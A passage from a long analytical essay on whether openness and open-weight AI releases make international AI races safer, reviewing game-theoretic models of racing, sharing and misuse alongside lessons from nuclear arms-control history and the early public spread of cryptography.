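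The same paper illustrates decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American officials could forecast how long a bomb would take. Spending then rose steeply, and the project went ahead with its first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Greater decisiveness could explain this, but the United States had also entered the war, which would have raised enmity.

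### Enmity and shared responsibility for safety

In all these models, more enmity never makes a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high for two reasons. The states may be old rivals, or the technology may shift so much power that losing to even a fairly friendly state would be dangerous. By contrast, a next-generation tank would not justify cutting many corners on safety, whoever the rival was. Diplomacy can ease the rivalry, but it has less influence over how much power a technology brings.

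An extension of the model covers races in which the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing a dangerous system before the race ends. The winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for 1 − γ. As γ falls from 1 towards 0.5, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to its rival. In the first worked case, with no information and no luck, setting γ to 0.5 halves each state's safety and raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 1/2.

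This result counts against open weights. Publishing a powerful model increases the number of people whose mistakes can hurt everyone, so a government's own caution protects it less. The effect is probably smaller for a model that can do only limited damage.

### When a laggard catches up

The models so far give each state a single decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets two states wait and learn. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. In one example, a state below level 3 has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys its most capable version, compared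 with 1% if it deploys a version one level lower.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can deploy its level-1 version at a risk of 11%, or wait until it reaches level 2 and deploy an equally capable version at a risk of 1%. When enmity is high and the level-1 version has a decent chance of winning, the laggard deploys while it is behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the level-1 version is unlikely to win, the laggard waits until it catches up. Both states then deploy, so catching up raises the risk. Under some further conditions, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the level-1 version ends the race is above a certain threshold.

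This supports the case for openness only when two powers are hostile and the weaker one is close enough to gamble. The United States and China may fit this case. But Stafford and colleagues warn that openness could turn a laggard too weak to gamble into one that can. They add that a state with a temporary advantage would have an incentive to use it quickly, before its secrets got out.

Their model also raises a problem for the proposal to publish safety methods while keeping capabilities private. Making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. In an example with enmity at 0.3, if the most capable version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. If safety research cuts that risk to just under 17%, both states deploy their most capable versions at every stage, and the overall chance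 of disaster rises. Bitter rivals are more likely to deploy dangerous versions anyway, so sharing safety research is more likely to help them. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, so real races could turn out worse.

### Rivals who can respond

Arms-control negotiators want to see a rival's programme mainly to check that the rival is keeping its word. Armstrong's model leaves out such checks because no team in it can react to what another does.

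Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. The firms can both keep pace with safety research, each ready to race if the other does. But if each sees the other's progress only after a delay L, a firm that cheats can run at full speed for that long before its rival notices, gaining a lead of L(1 − g). If safety research advances at half of top speed and the delay is a year, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to six months' progress at full speed.

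In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is moderate, mutual restraint is possible only if the delay between internal development and deployment is short enough. Restraint is impossible at any delay if the danger is low, and possible at every delay if it is high. Faster detection can therefore help rivals cooperate, as advocates of openness hope. But publishing weights does not shorten the delay, because outsiders see an AI system only when its developer releases it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the companies instead.

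A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop permanently and finds that both may race until disaster if each takes too long to learn that the other has stopped. When firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, however, faster detection means that each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A small increase in transparency can therefore make an early stop harder to achieve, even though a larger increase makes it easier.

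There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they can see a rival's moves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The unsafe move earned more but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose it more when behind, though this result was less robust. The researchers had not planned these two comparisons in advance, and the two they had planned, on the level of risk and on players' attitudes to risk, showed no significant effect. No group raced in secret, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding the moves would have made people more careful.

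### Knowing about a capability and having it

In all of these models, openness means knowing what a rival can do. Publishing weights also gives rivals the capability itself. Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technology only briefly, as a way to reduce enmity. In Stafford's model a laggard can catch up, but only through its own research.

A state can still hide what it adds to a published model, so the real situation is somewhere between private and public knowledge. Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models also take the level of information as given, but governments choose what to reveal and may bluff, as Khrushchev did. Neither model includes agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues concede are harder to reach when teams keep secrets.

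The first worked case can be extended by adding a published model that lifts any team with a capability below 1 to exactly 1, keeping μ = 2, e = 1 and public information. A quarter of the time, both teams then have a capability of exactly 1 and take no precautions. Because the release narrows the gap between the teams, the overall risk rises from 5/12 to 2/3. Luck would reduce this effect, since exact ties are so dangerous only when the best performer always wins. The release should also lower enmity by making losing less painful, because the loser still has a good free model. But if enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is still 48%, compared with 42% before the release. Enmity would have to fall to about 0.35 for the race to be as safe as it was before.

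## Models of who gains when technology is shared

Publishing an AI model gives weaker rivals a new capability without requiring anything in return. A leader could instead share technology only with rivals that show restraint. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model such a deal in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar offer of civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

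### Sharing in return for restraint

In one model, two states are developing a technology whose failures could hurt both. They can make a pact in which the lagging state gives up one line of research and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. No higher authority can enforce the pact, so it holds only if each state prefers keeping it to breaking it.

The laggard complies because the leader will otherwise stop sharing, and the leader complies because the laggard would otherwise start racing again. The leader might then lose, and a second programme would add to the risk of accidents. But the laggard's threat works only while it is close enough to have some chance of winning. Sharing keeps it close, because the leader hands over older discoveries as it makes new ones.

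Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not have this effect, because the gap would grow every year until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race while it still can. Stafford and Trager therefore find that sharing technology can work when the leader cannot credibly promise to keep paying.

When the rewards for coming first are high, the two states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, winning the race is worth 20 more to each state than losing it. Under a deal to share the leader's technology and avoid a race, the leader loses 2, after allowing for the accidents the deal prevents, and the laggard gains 4 in technology and saved research. If the laggard has a 5% chance of winning a race, the leader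 loses only 1 on average by racing, so it refuses to share. If the laggard has a 30% chance, it gains 6 on average by racing, which is more than the 4 it would get from the deal, so it turns the deal down. Both states accept only when the laggard's chance is between 10% and 20%.

The leader is willing to share only because the stakes are high. If winning were worth only 3 more than losing, racing an equally strong rival would reduce the leader's payoff by 1.5 on average, which is less than the deal would.

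Stafford and Trager also find that these bargains do not require perfect monitoring. A laggard that does forbidden research in secret must fund it and risks losing the shared technology if the leader finds out. This is less reassuring for AI than for most technologies, because a state that starts from a downloaded model can make substantial progress with a small programme that is easy to hide.

A leader may also hold back without any deal. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It pauses because a disaster would end its own profits. In this model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a laggard adds no risk by catching up. In Stafford and Trager's model, catching up does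 add risk, which gives the leader a reason to offer the laggard something in return for holding back. Their assumption seems more realistic for accidents, since two states deploying new systems can make more mistakes than one.

Under the pact, the leader chooses what to share and with whom, and stops if the other side cheats. A developer that publishes a model's weights instead gives them to every state, regardless of its restraint, and cannot take them back. It can then only threaten to withhold its next model. Publication also narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which the pact preserves. In the example above, if a release raised the laggard's chance of winning from 15% to 25%, the laggard would reject a deal it would previously have accepted.

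The pact also requires the leader to separate the technology it shares from the technology it wants the laggard to give up. This is hard with a general-purpose model, because the same weights can help both a hospital and a cyberattack unit. A leader might find it easier to share safety methods or specialised scientific models.

American companies lead in AI with closed models, while most of the capable open-weight models come from China. The pact explains why a leader might share with a laggard, but not why a laggard would give its work to everyone, including the leader.

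### Why a laggard publishes

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) offers an explanation of why developers open their AI models. It assumes that each developer, which can be a company or a country, tries to maximize its own progress minus that of its best rival. Opening a model brings the developer a gain δ from the wider community, which may fix bugs, suggest improvements or improve the developer's reputation and so help it recruit. It also gives each rival a gain Δ, because rivals can study the model and build on it. A developer opens its model if its own gain is larger than the resulting increase in its best rival's progress.

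Suppose a leader has made 10 units of progress and a laggard 6. If the laggard opens its model, the laggard gains 1 unit and the leader gains 0.4. If the leader opens its model, the leader also gains 1 unit, but the laggard gains 2 because it has more to learn.

| Who opens | Leader's progress | Laggard's progress | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the laggard | 10.4 | 7 | 3.4 |
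| Only the leader | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Both | 11.4 | 9 | 2.4 |

The leader's lead shrinks by 0.6 units if the laggard publishes its technology and by 1 unit if the leader does, whatever the other side chooses. So the laggard publishes and the leader stays closed, which is roughly the pattern between Chinese and American developers.

Total progress would be highest if both developers published, at 20.4 units compared with 17.4. Mladenovic and colleagues give a condition under which developers' own choices should maximise total progress, but in this example the condition is met and the developers' choices do not. When every release helps everyone at least a little, total progress is always highest if everyone publishes, but a leader that cares only about its lead will often refuse.

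With two developers, the choice to open depends only on how much a release helps each of them, so the starting positions of 10 and 6 do not affect either decision. The laggard opens because, by assumption, its release helps the leader very little. Mladenovic and colleagues make the same assumption about developers that are far behind, and call it reasonable but do not derive or test it. It could be wrong if, for example, a laggard with few chips invented a more efficient training method and a leader with many more chips gained more from it than the laggard did.

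If the assumption is right, an open developer that catches up may lose its reason to stay open. As its models approach the frontier, rivals can learn more from them. Once a release helps the best rival by more than 1 unit in this example, the developer does better by closing, as Meta did in 2026 when it launched its Muse Spark model without downloadable weights. In the published model, the gains are fixed and each developer chooses only once, so it does not capture this change over time. The change is still a serious reason to doubt that open models will reach the frontier and stay there. A government planning a secret programme over several years could reasonably bet that developers will stop releasing open models once they are good enough to matter.

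With more than two developers, a laggard also has to consider who will become its best rival. If a third developer is at 9.5 units and gains 2 when the laggard publishes everything, it reaches 11.5 and overtakes the leader. The laggard's best rival is then 1.5 units better than before, while the laggard has gained only 1, so the laggard prefers to stay closed.

The laggard does better still by opening about 31% of the way. The third developer then only just draws level with the leader, and the laggard is closer to the front than if it had published everything or nothing. This may be one reason developers publish weights but withhold their training data and code. The example also shows that a small change in one rival's position can reverse the predicted decision.

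Economic models without a race give partly similar results. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies a developer that shares revenue with a company that adapts the developer's model for customers. Without regulation, the developer tends to release a weaker model more openly and may keep a strong one fully closed.

A developer in a strong position can still sometimes gain from openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer whose business customer gets better at using its model over time. Publishing more makes the model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes a competitor's model easier to adopt. When the customer learns little, the developer expects to lose it anyway, so it opens fully and charges a high fee while it can. When the customer learns somewhat more, the developer restricts openness to keep it. When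 the customer learns a great deal, switching is unattractive enough that the developer can open up again, though not completely.

A developer that closes its models when it reaches the frontier might therefore reopen them later if customers become attached to them. Its reasons would be commercial, and a government could override them. A government could also try to require full openness, but Xu and colleagues find that such a rule can backfire. If the developer cannot keep its customers under the rule, it may raise its initial fee so much that they use the model less, even though the model is more open.

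### Whom withholding delays

None of these models of developers' incentives includes misuse. Commey starts from a finished AI model that could help both attackers and defenders, and compares what each group gains if the developer publishes it. Withholding an AI model delays only those who can't get the same capability another way, such as through theft, distillation or a rival's release.

Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, look for substitutes. Defenders, such as software maintainers and small companies, do too, but usually with fewer resources. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get.

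Each of the first two groups finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If there are several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, about 1.43 years. These values are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured either rate.

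After t years of withholding, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − exp(−λt). Publication gives it the capability for certain. If the capability is worth q to the group, publication therefore adds

q·exp(−λt)

to what the group could expect to have at time t anyway. With Commey's rates, publication adds the following shares of q.

| Time since release | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
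|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | nearly 1 |

Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the technology, so their λ is close to zero and they gain nearly the full amount from publication. Publication makes the most difference to the people with the fewest resources, including both excluded defenders and petty criminals.

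Defenders gain a larger share than sophisticated adversaries because defenders find substitutes more slowly. But the capability may be more useful to one group than the other. Commey's baseline sets this usefulness, q, at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, publication adds more to the adversaries' expected capability for about the first seven months, and more to the defenders' after that. Adversaries can also gain more if they find substitutes more slowly than defenders. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability after a year.

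Withholding an AI model from a rival great power may achieve little, because such a power is about as sophisticated as an adversary can be. If it already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not reduce its capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Likewise, publication does little to put two great powers on an equal footing if both would soon have had the capability anyway. The theoretical model is therefore more informative about crime than about whether a state will start a secret programme. States keep such programmes secret in the hope of gaining a capability for which their rivals have no substitute.

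### When publication beats control

A release can help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries and still do more harm than good. Commey therefore compares the overall effects of publishing a model with those of keeping it under controlled access, starting with a simple case in which harm rises in proportion to capability.

Let H be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from today onwards, counting future harm for less than present harm. Let N be the net value of all the other effects of publication. N includes better defence and wider access, minus opportunistic misuse and any lasting loss from being unable to recall the weights. Withholding prevents only part of H, because the adversaries eventually find a substitute. With a discount rate of ρ, the part it prevents is

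H·ρ / (λ + ρ).

Publication is better when N is larger than the part of H that withholding would prevent. In Commey's baseline, ρ is 0.35 and adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ of 0.95, so withholding prevents about 27% of H. If λ were only 0.2, withholding would prevent about 64%.

So if N is positive but smaller than H, publication is better when λ is above a single threshold, and control is better when λ is below it. For example, if N is a quarter of H, the threshold is 1.05, at which adversaries take a little under a year on average to find a substitute. If N is negative, there is no threshold, and control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. The common argument that hostile states will get the technology anyway is therefore not enough to justify publishing it. The benefits to defenders and ordinary users must also outweigh opportunistic misuse and the permanence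 of the release.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish it later. The period in between, or defender-first window, helps only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the probability that they succeed in time is

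[μ / (μ + λ)] · [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)],

where λ is the rate for sophisticated adversaries. In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders take just under five months on average. A three-month window then succeeds 42% of the time, a six-month window 60% and a one-year window 70%. Even an endless window would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time.

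In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use a model to examine why defenders need a head start. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and build a working exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, which takes up to nine weeks in the model. Each side can attempt one step per week, and better AI raises the chance that the step succeeds.

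Landolt and colleagues apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners before any public release. By their estimates, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit for it, while a defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to find the flaw and ship a patch. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve weeks on average. A defender with Mythos Preview is faster on average than that attacker, but still ships its patch first only about half the time.

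Giving both sides better AI models did not help defenders much. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' overall losses barely changed. When the two sides competed over two software flaws, the best modeled policy gave defenders a 24-week head start, which brought attack frequency back down to 0.27. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, which suggests that such a head start can be useful in practice.

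The exact figure of 24 weeks deserves little weight. The best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. Landolt and colleagues also chose a penalty for delay from the range in which neither immediate release nor the longest possible wait is best. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, estimated the chances of success from test results. The general conclusion that a head start is best is more robust. It held in 80% to 95% of runs when the researchers varied these estimates, depending on which pair of models they compared.

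But their attackers cannot get an equivalent model until the developer releases one. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary has a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks. An open-weight release from another country could end every defender's head start at once, so strong open models make early access for defenders less valuable.

Such a window may also create the kind of temporary lead that worries rival states. A government that receives a model to protect its networks can also use it to attack other networks. Its rivals may know the model exists, but they cannot test it or see what the government is doing with it until the window closes.

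### How much the ranking depends on the inputs

Commey's full model compares controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. In this version, harm grows disproportionately as attackers' capability lead over defenders widens. Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but the baseline assumes safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective.

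With the baseline inputs, the defender-first window does slightly better than open weights with safeguards. Controlled access is clearly worse, and minimally restricted weights are worst. The best window lasts 1.72 years. In the model, extending the window beyond a year hardly improves the defenders' chance of acting in time, but it does postpone opportunistic misuse and the permanent loss of control. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

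Commey tested how much the result depends on the inputs by varying 13 of them together in 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of these, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ranges, almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

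Opportunistic misuse affected the case for control more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries did. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. That share fell only from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary speed to 12.9% in the fastest. The size of the wider benefits from openness also had a large effect. A government deciding whether to restrict a model would therefore learn more from good evidence about ordinary criminals and users than from a better estimate of how quickly a rival state can catch up.

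The model also assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing, although a weaker AI model may be good enough for some attacks and useless for others. It assumes that the developer keeps to its announced policy, and the baseline assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately, but a small hospital may take much longer than an intelligence agency to start using a large model. When Commey added such delays to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders started using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

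The assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently is particularly doubtful for open-weight models. If a Chinese company publishes a comparable model, both groups can download it on the same day. Withholding the American model would then have delayed both groups about equally. The argument about unequal delay depends on the difference between 0.95 and 0.70, which would mostly disappear.

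## What nuclear and cryptographic history shows

The idea that openness could prevent an arms race is older than open-weight AI. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed it to the American and British governments in 1944, while they were building the atomic bomb.

### Bohr's open world

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. He expected other industrial countries to be able to build the weapon too, and he feared they would compete to do so in secret. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes the memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944, which proposed that states exchange information and open their industries, including their military preparations, to one another in return for a guarantee of common security. Bohr thought such concessions hardly conceivable without that guarantee.

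A second memorandum, from March 1945, called for universal access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major technical enterprise. Bohr thought this was practical because producing the explosive material took such an unusual industrial effort that inspectors with a right of access could supervise it. He also wanted the West to make the offer early, warning that if it waited until the bomb was finished, the offer might look like coercion, which no great nation would accept.

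Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944. In *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Aaserud calls the meeting a disaster. Churchill was busy preparing for D-Day and seems not to have let Bohr explain himself fully. Roosevelt was much more encouraging in August, but the two leaders met in September and agreed to investigate Bohr and make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote that Bohr ought to be confined. The physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite Bohr to Moscow, and the contact made both leaders suspicious, even though Bohr wrote his refusal with the help of the British secret service.

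Roosevelt and Churchill also seem to have misunderstood Bohr. In lectures printed in The New York Review of Books, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, explained that they rejected a plan to tell the world about the bomb, when Bohr had wanted a private approach to Stalin about how to control it. Instead, at Potsdam in July 1945, President Truman casually mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin, who already knew about it from his spies.

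Bohr tried again in 1948, when he urged the US secretary of state to offer the Soviet Union full mutual openness. He published his open letter on 9 June 1950, and the Korean War began sixteen days later.

No government made the offer when Bohr wanted it made, so the failure of his proposal does not show that Stalin would have refused it. There are still good reasons to think he would have. Bohr acknowledged that openness would demand greater changes of countries that were building new social structures "in temporary seclusion". A government that hides conditions at home from its own people and from foreigners has a reason to refuse openness even if it would reduce the danger of war.

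### The plan to control uranium

The United States did make a formal offer in 1946. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, to work out how international control could work in practice. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a ban on bombs that relied only on inspection. Making power-station fuel and making bomb material involve many of the same steps, so a country could do most of the work legally and then switch to making bombs. A single enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The inspectors would also struggle to keep up with new methods, because they would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

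The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should carry out all the dangerous activities itself. Any country running its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The plan depended on uranium being physically necessary for both bombs and reactors. Barnard and colleagues remarked that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

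The plan released information in stages. Other governments would first get enough theory to judge the proposal. Acheson's committee thought this theory might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. Industrial know-how would follow once the new authority needed it, and the design of the bomb would come last. Oppenheimer and the other consultants wrote that once the plan was in full operation there would be no more atomic secrets. They accepted that the plan might end the American monopoly sooner, but they expected the monopoly to end anyway.

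Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. That summer the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific.

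Historians and policy researchers still disagree about who was to blame. *Are you really in a race?* cites both American lack of interest and Stalin's distrust. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports the view that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International control of powerful technology* that secrecy in such negotiations can also damage deliberation inside governments and the trust that cooperation needs.

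### What the spies achieved

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and in August 1949 Soviet scientists tested a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved them a year or two. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, which took much longer than learning the design.

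Hatz reports that, based on this, the philosopher Toby Ord expects key ideas would leak even from an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos's. Ord thinks rivals would therefore stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work.

But the episode counts against the claim that states race less when they expect to lose their lead soon. Five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Losing a lead can push a government to seek a new one, especially when it thinks a better technology is within reach. The United States also tightened its secrecy after discovering the spies.

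### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most successful nuclear agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, commits states to sharing technology selectively. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty bans those powers from helping anyone else build a bomb. It resembles Stafford and Trager's pact, in which a leader shares some technology with a rival that gives up the rest.

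Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation* argues that this is mainly because most other governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and chose not to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably made that choice easier by reassuring governments about their neighbours, but American security guarantees also mattered, and many countries never had much interest in nuclear weapons.

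The civilian trade sometimes aided weapons programmes. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they also faced military threats.

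The two superpowers cooperated on this treaty despite their rivalry. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as described by Hatz, this became possible once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading further. Publishing a model's weights instead gives the technology to every country, so the treaty is poor evidence that open weights would lead to cooperation. It better supports the narrower view that the United States and China might cooperate against misuse by others.

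### Soviet sites open to foreign scientists

Bohr's proposal came closest to a trial in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to test new warheads and argued that nobody could verify a moratorium.

That October, at a Copenhagen conference on Bohr's open world, Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up instruments around its main nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. By July 1986, seismologists working for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the site (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025, *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*). Many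 members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, disliked such one-sided openness. When Gorbachev wondered whether to let the work go ahead, Velikhov replied that the Americans had already arrived, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013).

Velikhov arranged several more visits over the next three years.

| Year | What foreigners saw | What they learned | What followed |
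|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The area around the Kazakh test site | The Soviet Union would accept monitors on its territory | The US House of Representatives voted for a one-year test moratorium, but US testing continued until 1992 |
| 1987 | A radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk | Its position broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence | The Soviet government offered to dismantle it a year later |
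| 1989 | Lasers at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had called anti-satellite weapons | The lasers had outputs of about 100 watts and 20 kilowatts, while the United States was testing a megawatt laser | American weapons experts dismissed them as toys |
| 1989 | A nuclear-armed missile on a cruiser in the Black Sea | A Soviet helicopter could detect warheads from up to 70 metres away | The two countries agreed a limit of 880 sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles each, without verification |

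The Sary Shagan visit is the best example of openness correcting an exaggerated fear. The Krasnoyarsk visit confirmed an American accusation but still helped the two sides settle a dispute. Monitoring the test site probably added less technical information than it appeared to, because instruments in Norway had already detected a half-kiloton explosion there from 4,000 kilometres away in 1979. Having American scientists in Kazakhstan mattered mainly because it showed Congress that the Soviet Union would accept inspection.

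Von Hippel and colleagues took part in these events and credit Velikhov with an essential role in ending the arms race. The visits clearly helped, but Gorbachev already wanted to end the race when they began. The 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles came after he stopped insisting on limits to American missile defence. The visits are therefore stronger evidence that openness helps leaders reach an agreement they already want than that it makes them want one.

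### From atomic openness to open AI

Ashutosh Jogalekar, a scientist and writer, and Charles Oppenheimer, Robert Oppenheimer's grandson, use this history to argue that open AI, if it keeps pace with private systems, would restrain states in the way Bohr hoped. They treat Bohr's failure as a warning of what happens when governments choose secrecy at the start.

The history supports the case for openness on two points. Atomic secrecy did not keep the bomb from the rival it was mainly meant to exclude, and negotiations became easier when the Soviet Union opened its sites. But Bohr wanted governments to let each other see their laboratories, factories and military preparations. Velikhov's visitors saw a warhead on a ship without receiving its design. An equivalent for AI would be to let Chinese scientists examine unreleased American models and American scientists visit Chinese military data centres.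 Publishing weights is very different, because a company can do it without its government opening anything.

Bohr hoped for a world without atomic secrets, and Oppenheimer recalled that the 1946 report disappointed Bohr because it did not make this central. In that world, though, an international body would have controlled the uranium, so a country with a complete bomb design would still have lacked the material to build a bomb. Someone who downloads model weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

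Those computers are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. The comparison works fairly well for training a leading model, which takes a data centre too large to hide easily. It works much less well for running a small open model on an ordinary computer, which is closer to the clay and iron that worried Barnard and colleagues. Another difference is that inspectors can identify weapons-grade uranium by measuring it, but a chip that trains a medical model looks the same as one that trains a model for cyberattacks.

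Nuclear history also bears on the proposal to publish AI safety methods while keeping capabilities private. Hatz describes research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust between countries, because each side risked exposing sensitive information about its own weapons. A published paper may be enough to pass on a simple method for testing AI models, but helping to secure a particular military system would reveal much more.

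At the Open World Conference (2025), held to discuss the relevance of Bohr's letter today, the political scientist Ole Wæver argued that nobody can settle the value of openness in advance for every technology. He recommended asking of each technology whether wider access multiplies the danger and whether defence can keep up with attack. On both questions, cryptography is a more useful comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are.

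### How strong encryption became public

In the early 1970s, intelligence agencies had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The most important Western agencies were the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman broke the government monopoly on cryptography in 1976 with *New Directions in Cryptography*. Until then, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how two people could agree on a key over a line that anyone might be tapping.

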